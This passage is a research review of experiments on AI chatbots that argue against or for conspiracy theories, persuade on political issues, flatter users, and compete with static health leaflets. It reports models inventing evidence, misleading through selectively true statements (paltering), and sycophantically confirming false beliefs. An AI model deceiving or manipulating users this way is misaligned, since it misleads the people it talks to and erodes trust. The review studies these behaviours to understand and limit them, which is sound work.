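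Some results fit this suspicion. The model cited credible sources in 80% of its first messages in the standard version and 2% in the no-facts version. Conversations that relied more on sources and experts also had larger falls in belief, by about 3.2 points per standard deviation. The election experiments are more troubling. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned which candidate each person heard about, so facts helped the models pull similar groups of people in opposite directions. Either carefully selected true facts or false claims could do that. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that Hackenburg and colleagues found the political chatbots that shared the most facts were the most persuasive but also made the most inaccurate claims. Belief in a conspiracy theory also rises after "bunking", in which a model argues for it.

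Other results suggest that people do weigh what the model tells them. If looking well informed were enough, more detail should persuade more people. But across 1,963 conversations in the two experiments of *Just the Facts*, each additional specific claim was associated with almost no difference in how much belief changed (−0.003 points, interval −0.10 to 0.09). Belief fell further when the model reasoned more about what would have to be true if the theory were right. When the share of such claims was 10 percentage points higher, belief fell by about 1.5 points more. One example is the argument that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years, which readers can judge without looking anything up.

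This also makes "facts" a slightly misleading name for what persuades people. The technique most closely tied to belief change, at 4.9 points per standard deviation, was what the researchers called "Facts & Evidence", which includes offering alternative explanations and pointing out faulty logic as well as presenting contradicting evidence. Within the standard version, messages with more specific claims tended to score lower on this technique (a correlation of −0.30). The rating seems to measure how well the model rebutted the person's case more than how many facts it listed.

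The researchers had a web-searching model judge each focal belief, and it classed about 70% of those in the first experiment as false or mostly false. The standard dialogue lowered belief in these by 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 across all focal beliefs. In the second experiment the difference was smaller, 14.0 against 13.2. This is a further hint that the chatbot could not make every rebuttal equally convincing, because if it could, it should have done as well against theories with some truth in them. But it may also have argued less firmly against those theories.

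These patterns are weaker evidence than the comparison between the eight versions, because the model's arguments weren't randomly assigned. The model tailored them to the theory and the person, and some theories are easier to rebut than others.

Costello and colleagues found no sign that people who had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their minds less. This counts against the idea that believers had just never met good counterevidence. Bad earlier arguments could explain the result, but then people who remembered those arguments as weak should have been the easiest to persuade with better ones, and they changed less than others. Some of them probably find any argument against their theory weak.

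To test whether real evidence persuades people more than the appearance of evidence, researchers would have to keep the model's conclusion the same and vary only the truth of its claims. Two groups who believe the same false theory would get rebuttals aimed at their own reasons, matched for length, specificity and how impressive the sources seem. One group would get true claims and the other plausible inventions, which the researchers would have to correct afterwards. If belief fell equally in both groups, the appearance of evidence would be enough to persuade people. If it fell further with true claims, their truth must make some difference, perhaps because they fit better with what people already know. Bunking experiments can't settle this alone, because they change the conclusion as well as the evidence.

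Researchers could test this without lying to participants by having the model give some of them true, detailed, well-sourced facts that have nothing to do with their reasons for believing. If the appearance of expertise is what persuades people, these facts should work about as well as facts that address their reasons directly. Researchers could also pay participants to look up a few of the model's claims before giving their second rating. Anyone persuaded by sound evidence should stay persuaded, while the effect of invented evidence should shrink.

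## What happens when the model must tell the truth

Bunking experiments can show how much a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on the truth. If people can tell sound evidence from invented evidence while they chat, a model should have a truth advantage, meaning that it moves them further towards accurate beliefs than towards false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues tested for this advantage in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. They found no advantage in the average change in belief when GPT-4o was free to lie, but a clear one when they told it to be accurate.

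### Arguing for and against the same theories

For this comparison, the researchers recruited people who were unsure, because committed believers' ratings have little room to rise. Testing correction on believers and bunking on sceptics wouldn't have worked either, since the two groups differ in many other ways. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they had doubts about and explained why they partly believed it and partly didn't. Only people who rated their belief in it above 25 and below 75 could continue, and the average rating in the first experiment was 55.

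A computer then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either for or against the theory. Participants could send between two and ten messages, and most sent four or five. In the first three experiments, a typical conversation lasted five to six minutes.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards, and the second used the standard GPT-4o. In both, the system prompt asked the model to make the most compelling case possible and allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. The third experiment also used the standard model, but the researchers no longer allowed it to invent evidence and told it to aim for factual accuracy as well as persuasion.

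Afterwards, a different AI model with web access scored each checkable claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The researchers counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

| | GPT-4o, almost no safeguards | Standard GPT-4o | Standard GPT-4o, truth constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Rise in belief after bunking (points) | 13.6 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Fall in belief after correcting dialogue (points) | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.0 |
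| Average veracity score, bunking | 65.0 | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Average veracity score, correcting | 77.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| False claims, bunking | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims, correcting | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

When allowed to lie, the model moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. Arguing for the theory (bunking) had the larger effect by 1.5 points in the first experiment (95% interval −1.0 to 4.0), and arguing against it (debunking) had the larger effect by 1.0 points in the second (−1.7 to 3.6). Despite its safeguards, the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, one participant in the second experiment went from 49% to 99% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour.

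None of the experiments included an unrelated chat as a control, so ratings may have drifted for reasons other than the arguments. A general downward drift would make correction look stronger than it was and bunking look weaker, so it couldn't have hidden an advantage for the truth, although an upward drift could have.

The averages hide a difference in how many people changed their minds a lot. In the first experiment, 16% of the correcting group moved at least 40 points in the model's direction, compared with 7% of the bunking group. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. However, the scale could explain some of the difference, because only people who start at 60 or below can rise by 40 points, and only people who start at 40 or above can fall by that much. The average start was 55, so more people probably had room for a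 large fall than for a large rise.

Participants didn't seem to notice that the bunking model was less accurate. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than the correcting model's, and no more biased. They may have liked a model that agreed with the side of them that found the theory plausible. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, people rated the correcting model higher, so it isn't clear which they preferred.

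Everyone in the bunking groups then learned that the AI had probably given them false information, and GPT-4o rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. The person worried about aircraft finished at 10%. These results are reassuring about the participants, but people misled by a chatbot elsewhere are unlikely to be told so immediately and given a point-by-point rebuttal.

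### What the truth constraint changed

Under the truth constraint, belief fell by 11.0 points after a correcting dialogue and rose by only 4.6 after bunking, a truth advantage of 6.4 points. The correcting model's effect was 1.9 points smaller than in the second experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model had already been fairly accurate, so the new instruction ruled out little of what it had been saying.

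Within the range tested, greater accuracy doesn't seem to make a correcting chatbot more or less persuasive. Across the three experiments, the average veracity of the correcting model's claims rose from 77 to 90 and the share of false ones fell from about 12% to 4%, but its effect on belief stayed about the same. This comparison is rough because the researchers recruited each sample separately, and participants in the third experiment were about ten years younger on average than those in the first two. A difference of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

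Bunking became weaker partly because the model didn't argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was instructed to. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often started by laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

Even when the model did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than before. It kept 64% of the effect that the standard model had in the second experiment, or about 7.6 points. Weighting the two kinds of conversation by how common they were gives

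0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.3 points,

which is close to the 4.6 that the researchers measured. The truth constraint therefore took roughly 4 points off the bunking effect by weakening the arguments and another 3 by making the model change sides. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to the model changing sides, which doesn't quite match these figures. The split is only approximate, because the model probably balked at the theories that were hardest to defend.

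The truth advantage is less certain if we set aside the conversations where the model changed sides. The researchers did this, and kept only the correcting dialogues about beliefs the model would also have been willing to promote. Correction was then ahead by 3.1 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 6.1. That barely excludes zero, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance. So there is good evidence that a truth-constrained model is less useful to someone spreading conspiracy theories, but weaker evidence that an honest case against a false theory is more persuasive than a case for it built from accurate claims.

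### Misleading people with true statements

A rise of 7 or 8 points is still large for a model that is supposed to be truthful, since nearly all the theories were false. Costello and colleagues attribute it to paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, a model arguing that aircraft spray mind-altering chemicals can truthfully say that governments have released silver iodide from planes to produce rain, and that the US military once sprayed bacteria over San Francisco without telling residents. If the model leaves out that the white trails behind aircraft are mostly ice, the reader may reach a false conclusion.

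The model could raise belief without permission to lie. In all three experiments, most of what it wrote when bunking was accurate. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average veracity, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The first two increases are nearly as large as those across all bunking conversations. These conversations weren't randomly selected, and they may have been about theories that resemble real scandals, which give a model more true material to use. Still, lies clearly don't explain most of the increase in belief.

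Fact-checking a chatbot's claims can miss paltering. A fact-checker who goes through the conversation about aircraft claim by claim will find no errors. The instruction in the third experiment had a similar limitation, because it required accurate arguments but not an accurate overall impression. A model told to leave people with an accurate overall impression would have to refuse to argue for almost any false theory.

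### Four newer models

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues found one model that came close to doing so. They assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models and again allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | Change in belief after bunking (points) | False claims when bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
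| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 resisted instructions to promote conspiracy theories so strongly that people who talked to it ended up believing them less. The other three models were effective at both promoting and correcting conspiracy beliefs, and their correcting dialogues lowered belief by 17.1 to 25.3 points. These effects are larger than GPT-4o's, but the conversations also contained about twice as many words, so it is unclear whether the newer models' advantage came from better arguments or from more text.

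Models that lied more were not clearly more persuasive. Of the three models that usually complied, Claude lied the least and raised belief the most, while Gemini lied the most and raised belief the least. This is weak evidence, because there were only three models and the margins of error were wide. Gemini's average was also lower because it complied less often.

The researchers also asked people to write an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After a correcting dialogue, the share of people who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably post against it rose by 22.2. Bunking by Claude, Grok and Gemini raised the share who would post in favour by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.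 Among conversations in which the model followed its instructions, correction had about three times as large an effect on posting as bunking did.

This suggests that a misleading chatbot may change what people privately think without leading many of them to promote the theory. Costello and colleagues suspect people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Consistent with that, the gap was just as wide among people whose private belief hadn't moved in the model's direction.

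They also argue that participants can't merely have been trying to please the researchers, because then bunking would have changed the posts as much as it changed the beliefs. That argument assumes participants felt the same pressure to please on both questions, which they may not have. Someone might move a slider towards a conspiracy theory to be agreeable but still not want the researchers to read a post endorsing it. Nobody published anything, so we don't know how these intentions would translate into real posts.

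### Why the most persuasive political chatbots were less accurate

A much larger set of experiments, on political opinions, seems to conflict with the evidence so far that accuracy doesn't make an honest persuader less persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 adults in the UK. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, and the researchers compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation. They also used AI to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after checking that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

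About 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| What the researchers compared | Persuasion (percentage points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | +2.3 (all models) | −16 (GPT-4o of March 2025) |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
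| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024, which differ in post-training | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to use fabricated information (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

Instructing the model to concentrate on facts was more persuasive than storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy that Hackenburg and colleagues tried. Given this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Under the combination of settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

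Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand, who worked on both studies, says, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracies were more likely a by-product of making so many claims than a cause of the persuasion. A model that must keep producing factual claims eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts making inaccurate ones.

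Telling Llama to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, which seems to confirm this. But this was a weak test of the effect of lying, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues' election studies also provide little evidence that accuracy makes chatbots more persuasive. Science News reports that the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Yet in the United States, the pro-Trump model moved Harris voters by almost 4 points, while the pro-Harris model moved Trump voters by about 2.3. The two groups of voters may have differed in how open they were to persuasion, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

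Both sets of results make sense if a truthful persuader is limited by how much good evidence there is for its side. There is plenty of evidence against most false conspiracy theories, so a model correcting one can stay accurate without running out. A model defending the theory runs out quickly, and then has to invent evidence, mislead with true statements or stop arguing. Political positions fall in between. Each side of an argument about taxing wealth has good facts to cite, but perhaps not 25 for one short conversation. This would explain why asking a model for more facts makes it less accurate on political issues, and why requiring accuracy does little to reduce its persuasiveness when it debunks a false theory.

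Having less to say doesn't fully explain why truthful bunking was weaker. The average number of relevant, checkable claims per conversation, over bunking and correcting together, fell only from 12.6 without the truth constraint to 12.0 with it. The quality of the material may have mattered more. A true but vaguely suspicious fact is probably less convincing than an invented memo in which an official admits to the plot. The model may also have argued less confidently when it had to be accurate.

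The evidence is also mixed on whether making more claims increases persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average results of their eight persuasion strategies and found that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. But *Just the Facts* found that extra claims made no measurable difference to conspiracy believers. Perhaps a large amount of information can sway someone with an opinion on housing policy, while a conspiracy believer needs an answer to a particular objection. The eight strategies also differed in ways other than their number of claims, and those differences may explain some of the apparent benefit of each extra claim.

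### Does training for accuracy help?

The truth constraint was only an instruction. No published experiment seems to have directly tested how post-training a model for accuracy affects how well it corrects false beliefs. A direct test would compare a copy of a model trained for greater accuracy with an unchanged copy, having both argue with people who hold misconceptions.

The closest evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations. The accuracy of the models' claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, but the models didn't become noticeably more or less persuasive. Something similar happened to the correcting model in the GPT-4o experiments. The Llama evidence is indirect because the researchers were training for persuasion, the accuracy was a side effect, and the subject was political opinion.

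OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o made the newer version more persuasive but considerably less accurate. Outsiders can't see what the company changed, so we can't tell whether the same part of the training caused both effects.

GPT-5.2 is the best evidence that developers can create a truth advantage. Its advantage came almost entirely from which side it would argue for. If that is typical, training for honesty may mainly make models harder to misuse, with little effect on how well they correct misconceptions.

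### What developers ask of their models

Two of the companies whose models Costello and colleagues tested have published documents on how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is unusually strict about honesty. It rules out creating false impressions by any method, including "technically true statements", "selective emphasis" and "misleading implicature", which amounts to a ban on paltering. It also bars operators from instructing Claude to give users false information that could deceive them.

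The constitution makes an exception for what it calls performative assertions, statements that both sides understand are not the speaker's own view, so Claude can write a one-sided essay for a user who asks for one. The exception doesn't obviously cover the bunking experiment. The consent form warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, but they hadn't asked for a one-sided case and didn't know the model had been told to make one.

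The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is more permissive. By default, OpenAI's models shouldn't mislead anyone, either by making false statements or by withholding something that would change the person's understanding. But an operator can explicitly override this rule, and models should then comply "without trying to police the truth". According to the Spec, operators who use the models to mislead others may be violating OpenAI's usage policies.

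In the experiment, GPT-5.2 refused to invent evidence for conspiracy theories and Claude was more willing, the opposite of what one would expect from these documents alone. Other rules or other aspects of OpenAI's training may explain GPT-5.2's refusal. Whatever the reason, a company's published rules are a poor guide to what its models will do when an operator pressures them.

OpenAI has tried to measure how closely its models follow its rules, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test prompts based on those rules, with another OpenAI model grading the answers. GPT-4o followed the rules in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Honesty was among the areas that improved. However, Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts were simple everyday requests, so they don't test what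 happens when a system prompt asks for an elaborate deception. Newer models may also have scored better partly because they were trained on a version of the rules closer to the one in the test.

Under either document, a chatbot that no operator has told to argue would respond to a misconception by informing people and leaving the conclusion to them. OpenAI says its models may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but shouldn't try to persuade the user unless someone asks. Anthropic wants Claude to be willing to call a claim false but wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that small nudges could add up. This restraint may not make a model much less effective at changing beliefs, since in *Just the Facts* a model told only to inform people lowered belief about as much as one told to persuade them.

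### Models that agree too easily

Training can also make a model worse at correcting people. Developers usually train chatbots partly on feedback from users, who tend to reward answers they like. This encourages sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them even when they are wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too sycophantic, and blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In their documents, both companies tell their models not to behave this way.

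Sycophancy can arise even when a developer only wants a friendlier chatbot. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer and more empathetic answers. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks where safety matters. They promoted conspiracy theories and gave poor medical advice. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad.

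In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, the friendly standard version lowered belief as much as the less friendly ones, probably because the system prompt told the model to argue against the participant's belief, which left little room for agreement. Without such an instruction, a model trained for warmth may not argue against the belief at all. However, Ibrahim and colleagues tested only what the models wrote, not whether it changed anyone's beliefs.

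In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs with the help of a chatbot. The chatbot went along with the student's misconceptions on one program and corrected them on the other. The students took quizzes before and after each task to measure their beliefs. With the agreeable chatbot, they corrected fewer of their misconceptions and performed worse. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they hadn't noticed any difference.

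The researchers produced both chatbots by prompting the same model, so the experiment shows how sycophancy affects people but not how training affects sycophancy. Unlike most chatbots, the correcting chatbot also didn't have to work out where each student was wrong, because a separate model that had seen the solutions gave it a description of the student's mistakes.

Like paltering, sycophancy can mislead people without any false statements. Suppose someone is trying to work out which numbers from 1 to 100 fit a hidden rule. The rule allows all of them, but the person suspects that it allows only even ones. A chatbot that wants to be agreeable offers 8, 24 and 60 as examples, all of which do fit the rule. If the person assumes that the examples were picked at random, each one is twice as likely under the "even numbers" theory (1 in 50) as under the true rule (1 in 100). Three examples multiply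 the odds in favour of the wrong theory by

2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Someone who started out undecided between the two answers would now be about 89% sure of the wrong one, despite reasoning correctly from true information. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) develops an argument of this kind and tests it with people who had to discover a rule while talking to a chatbot. A popular chatbot's default replies had much the same effect as deliberately giving people evidence that confirmed their guess. People became more confident but got no closer to the right answer.

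Warning people about sycophancy may help only partly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) ran computer simulations in which some users knew that the chatbot might be telling them what they wanted to hear. These users could often spot an extremely sycophantic chatbot, because its replies followed their opinions so closely. But they were generally more likely to become convinced of something false with a sycophantic chatbot than with one that made errors unrelated to their beliefs.

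## Compared with static text

A correcting dialogue costs more than a leaflet and takes longer to get through, so it is worthwhile only if it corrects false beliefs better than the same facts on a page. The 2024 conspiracy experiments did not test this, because no participants read a static text. Later experiments made the comparison, with mixed results. Dialogues clearly outperformed static text on false beliefs about two recent shootings and on myths about psychology, but not on beliefs about genetically modified food or vaccination.

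### Conspiracy theories about two shootings

Costello and colleagues made the comparison in two experiments, each about a week after a shooting. The first included 472 people who believed a conspiracy theory about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, and the second included 1,042 who believed one about the killing of Charlie Kirk. Half of the participants discussed their theory with one of Google's Gemini models for at least five rounds, which took about seven minutes. A quarter read the list of 15 facts, and the rest chatted about cats and dogs.

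Both shootings happened after the models' training had ended, so the researchers wrote a fact base into the system prompt. It separated confirmed facts from rumours that had already proved false and from open questions, such as the gunman's motive. It included, for example, that the man who shot at Trump was a registered Republican who had once given $15 to a Democratic fundraising group. The fact base was the model's only information about the event in the first experiment, but in the second the model could also search the web to check facts. The fact base did not prevent the 34 conversations in which Gemini denied Kirk's murder.

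After the dialogue, belief was 5.6 points lower than after the list in the Trump experiment (95% interval 1.5 to 9.7) and 6.5 points lower in the Kirk experiment (3.4 to 9.5). The list itself did very little. Compared with the unrelated chat, it lowered belief by only

6.95 − 5.60 = 1.4 points

in the first experiment and by 1.0 in the second.

The dialogue's lead was less clear on other questions. In the Trump experiment, the gap between dialogue and list on whether there had been a cover-up was 3.2 points, a borderline result that could be due to chance. The dialogue did not, in either experiment, raise trust in the official explanation significantly more than the list did. The Kirk result is more robust. The researchers had registered their main analysis in advance, and the dialogue's lead over the list held even under very pessimistic assumptions about the people who quit. The lead in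 the smaller Trump experiment might not hold under such assumptions.

The model was more persuasive than the list of facts, but not simply because it offered more facts. Costello and colleagues sorted its sentences by persuasive strategy and compared them with earlier conversations about older theories. In the Trump conversations, the share of sentences offering evidence or reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower. The model's replies focused more on how little was known yet, on checking trustworthy sources and on questions for the believer to think about. They explained, for instance, that missing information isn't the same as a deliberate cover-up, which readers of a list of facts have to work out for themselves. The dialogue and the list therefore differed in their arguments as well as their format, and a page that made the same arguments might have done better than the list.

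The researchers also looked for later effects, but they asked about new events instead of the original shooting, so we don't know whether the dialogue's larger effect on the focal belief lasted.

A second attempt on Trump's life came two months after the first shooting, and 270 of the believers answered questions about it. The odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth were 0.52 times as high in the dialogue group as in the other two groups combined. In an early abstract, Costello and colleagues called the dialogue group "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about the new event, which overstates the effect. If 60% of the other two groups had thought only a powerful few would ever know the truth, an odds ratio of 0.52 would mean that about 44% of the dialogue group did.

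The Kirk follow-up was less encouraging. About a month after the experiment, 872 of the believers answered questions about an attack on a Mormon church in Michigan. Those who had taken part in the dialogue were no less suspicious of the official story than the others (a difference of 0.5 points, interval −2.4 to 3.3). They scored 3.3 points lower on belief in conspiracies generally, but this difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned. People whose belief about Kirk had dropped further tended to be less suspicious later, but this is only a correlation. Costello and colleagues now call the evidence for these later effects suggestive.

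### Myths about psychology

The advantage of dialogue extends beyond conspiracy theories to everyday misconceptions, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 adults online and asked each to explain the myth they believed most strongly. One group then discussed their myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three rounds. Another read a textbook-style passage about as long as a typical dialogue, and a third chatted about something unrelated.

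Belief averaged 50.7 points after the dialogue, 61.5 after the passage and 85.9 after the unrelated chat. After adjusting for starting beliefs, belief was 9.8 points lower with the dialogue than with the passage (interval 3.0 to 16.5). The difference was 12.2 points after ten days and 8.1 after two months, though the two-month interval included zero (−1.1 to 17.3).

Corbett and Tangen conclude that the dialogue and the passage had converged by two months, but their figures don't really support this. Among people who answered every survey, the average score was initially 9.9 points lower after the dialogue than after the passage, and still 9.4 points lower two months later. With only about 100 people left in each group, a gap of that size is difficult to distinguish from chance.

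The comparison group, however, who had chatted about something unrelated, fell from 85 points to 75 over the two months without any correction, which made both corrections look weaker by the end. Neither correction reduced belief in the other myths on the questionnaire, whereas the 2024 dialogues had slightly weakened belief in other conspiracy theories.

The passage may also have been weaker than a good refutation text, because it addressed the myth only indirectly, through an overview of the science.

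For political opinions, conversation had a larger advantage over static text. Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation with GPT-4o 41% more persuasive than a static message it had written, and the advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5. But the message was only 200 words long, about a minute's reading, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

### Where the text did as well

Altay and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Interactive Argumentation by Providing Counterarguments with a Chatbot*, came closer to comparing a conversation with the same facts on a page. They wrote rebuttals to the most common arguments against genetically modified food. Some participants saw all of the arguments and rebuttals at once, and others used a chatbot to pick the ones that mattered to them. Both groups had much more positive attitudes afterward than people who read a control message, and the researchers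 found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the list.

The chatbot was scripted, so choosing from its menu only loosely resembled a conversation. A language model might have done better with people whose objection wasn't on the menu. But if a chatbot's main benefit were letting people go straight to what concerns them, a menu should have been enough for that benefit to appear.

Two trials have since compared language models with official leaflets about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose child was, as far as they knew, unvaccinated. The parents rated how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year. About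 a week later, some read 589 to 680 words of material from their country's health agency. Others spent at least three minutes chatting with GPT-4o, which was told each parent's main reason for not vaccinating and instructed to encourage vaccination. One version of the chatbot used the model's usual paragraphs and bullet points, and the other kept to three sentences per message.

Compared with no message, the official text raised intentions by d = 0.53, the usual chatbot by 0.48 and the brief one by 0.33. The margins of error overlap, so the text may not have been better than either chatbot, but it showed no sign of being worse.

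After 45 days, only the text still had a detectable effect (d = 0.17). This is weak evidence that the effect of text lasts longer, because Sehgal and colleagues warn that they had too few participants for firm conclusions at 45 days. The results at 15 days are also inconsistent with the initial ones. The usual chatbot had the larger effect at the start, but only the brief chatbot still had an effect at 15 days, which looks more like noise than a real pattern. No group of parents reported more actual vaccinations than the parents who had received no message.

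The larger trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, included 7,368 Americans who had an unvaccinated child or no children yet. Compared with an unrelated chat, a dialogue with GPT-4 Turbo raised their intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points, and a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) raised it by 8.0. For a daughter, the figures were 7.7 and 5.5. The differences of about 2 points between dialogue and brochure weren't statistically significant, though even a trial this large could have missed a real advantage that small.

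The chatbot was persuasive but not much more so than an accurate brochure, and inaccuracy doesn't explain why. Another model with web access checked all 15,559 of the chatbot's claims, rated their accuracy at 95.4 out of 100 on average, and classified only 0.4% as medically inaccurate.

### How a weak comparison flatters the chatbot

One trial shows how much a chatbot's apparent value depends on what researchers compare it with. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) recruited 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who said they had never been screened for bowel cancer. Some talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that imitated motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. The others read a short story, an expert-written summary for patients or a single message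 by GPT-4.1. Both the chatbot and the message were tailored to age and gender. Everyone then rated how likely they were to take a stool test in the next year.

The chatbot's advantage was

- 13.8 points over the short story,
- about 6 points over the expert summary, and
- about 1 point over the message by GPT-4.1.

The same chatbot looked powerful when compared with the short story, but conversation showed no clear benefit over the GPT-4.1 message. The data are compatible with the chatbot being anywhere from 3 points worse than the message to nearly 5 points better.

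In an earlier study, *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines*, Altay, Hacquin and colleagues (2021) tested a scripted chatbot in France and found that a few minutes with it improved attitudes to vaccination and made people more willing to have the vaccine. The chatbot had answers to 51 common questions, which vaccine specialists had approved in advance (CNRS, *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*). The comparison group read one brief paragraph about the vaccines (Healthcare in Europe, *Addressing coronavirus vaccine hesitancy*), so the chatbot's users had access to far more information. The experiment is good evidence that the answers helped, but a web page with the same 51 answers might have worked as well, just as the list did for genetically modified food.

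It is even harder to judge a chatbot against static text when a trial has no comparison text. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, senior author of the three-country HPV trial, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*, "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." Hou and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, gave parents of schoolgirls in China access to a chatbot for two weeks. By the end, 7.1% of the daughters had received the HPV vaccine or had an appointment, against 1.8% in schools that carried on as usual. Vaccinations and bookings are much better evidence than intentions, but we can't tell how many of those parents would have acted after two weeks with a good leaflet.

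### Why the results differ

The table shows the static text's effect as a percentage of the dialogue's effect in each experiment. Both effects are relative to a group that got no persuasive message on the subject. The percentages are rough because the margins of error are wide, especially in the smaller experiments.

| Experiment | Static text | Effect of text | Effect of dialogue | Text as share of dialogue |
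|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, Kirk | List of 15 facts | 1.0 points | 7.5 points | 13% |
| Costello and colleagues, Trump | List of 15 facts | 1.4 points | 7.0 points | 19% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, stool test | Expert summary | 7.5 points | 13.8 points | 54% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, politics (GPT-4o) | 200-word AI message | about 7 points | about 10 points | 71% |
| Corbett and Tangen, psychology myths | Textbook-style passage | 26.8 points | 36.6 points | 73% |
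| *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, sons | CDC brochure | 8.0 points | 9.7 points | 83% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, stool test | Single AI message | 12.9 points | 13.8 points | 93% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV, usual chatbot | Official health material | d = 0.53 | d = 0.48 | 110% |

The quality of the writing matters. In the bowel cancer trial, the GPT-4.1 message raised intentions by about 5 points more than the expert summary, although neither was interactive. The summary explained official screening recommendations, while the message addressed the reader directly, mentioned responsibility to family and set out the next step. The message was also a little easier to read. The official HPV material may have done about as well as the chatbots because it also argued for vaccination. One of the CDC pages that the researchers used is called "Reasons to Get Vaccinated".

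But that advantage applied only to stool tests. Neither the message nor the chatbot did better than the expert summary at persuading people to have a colonoscopy, which is much more unpleasant.

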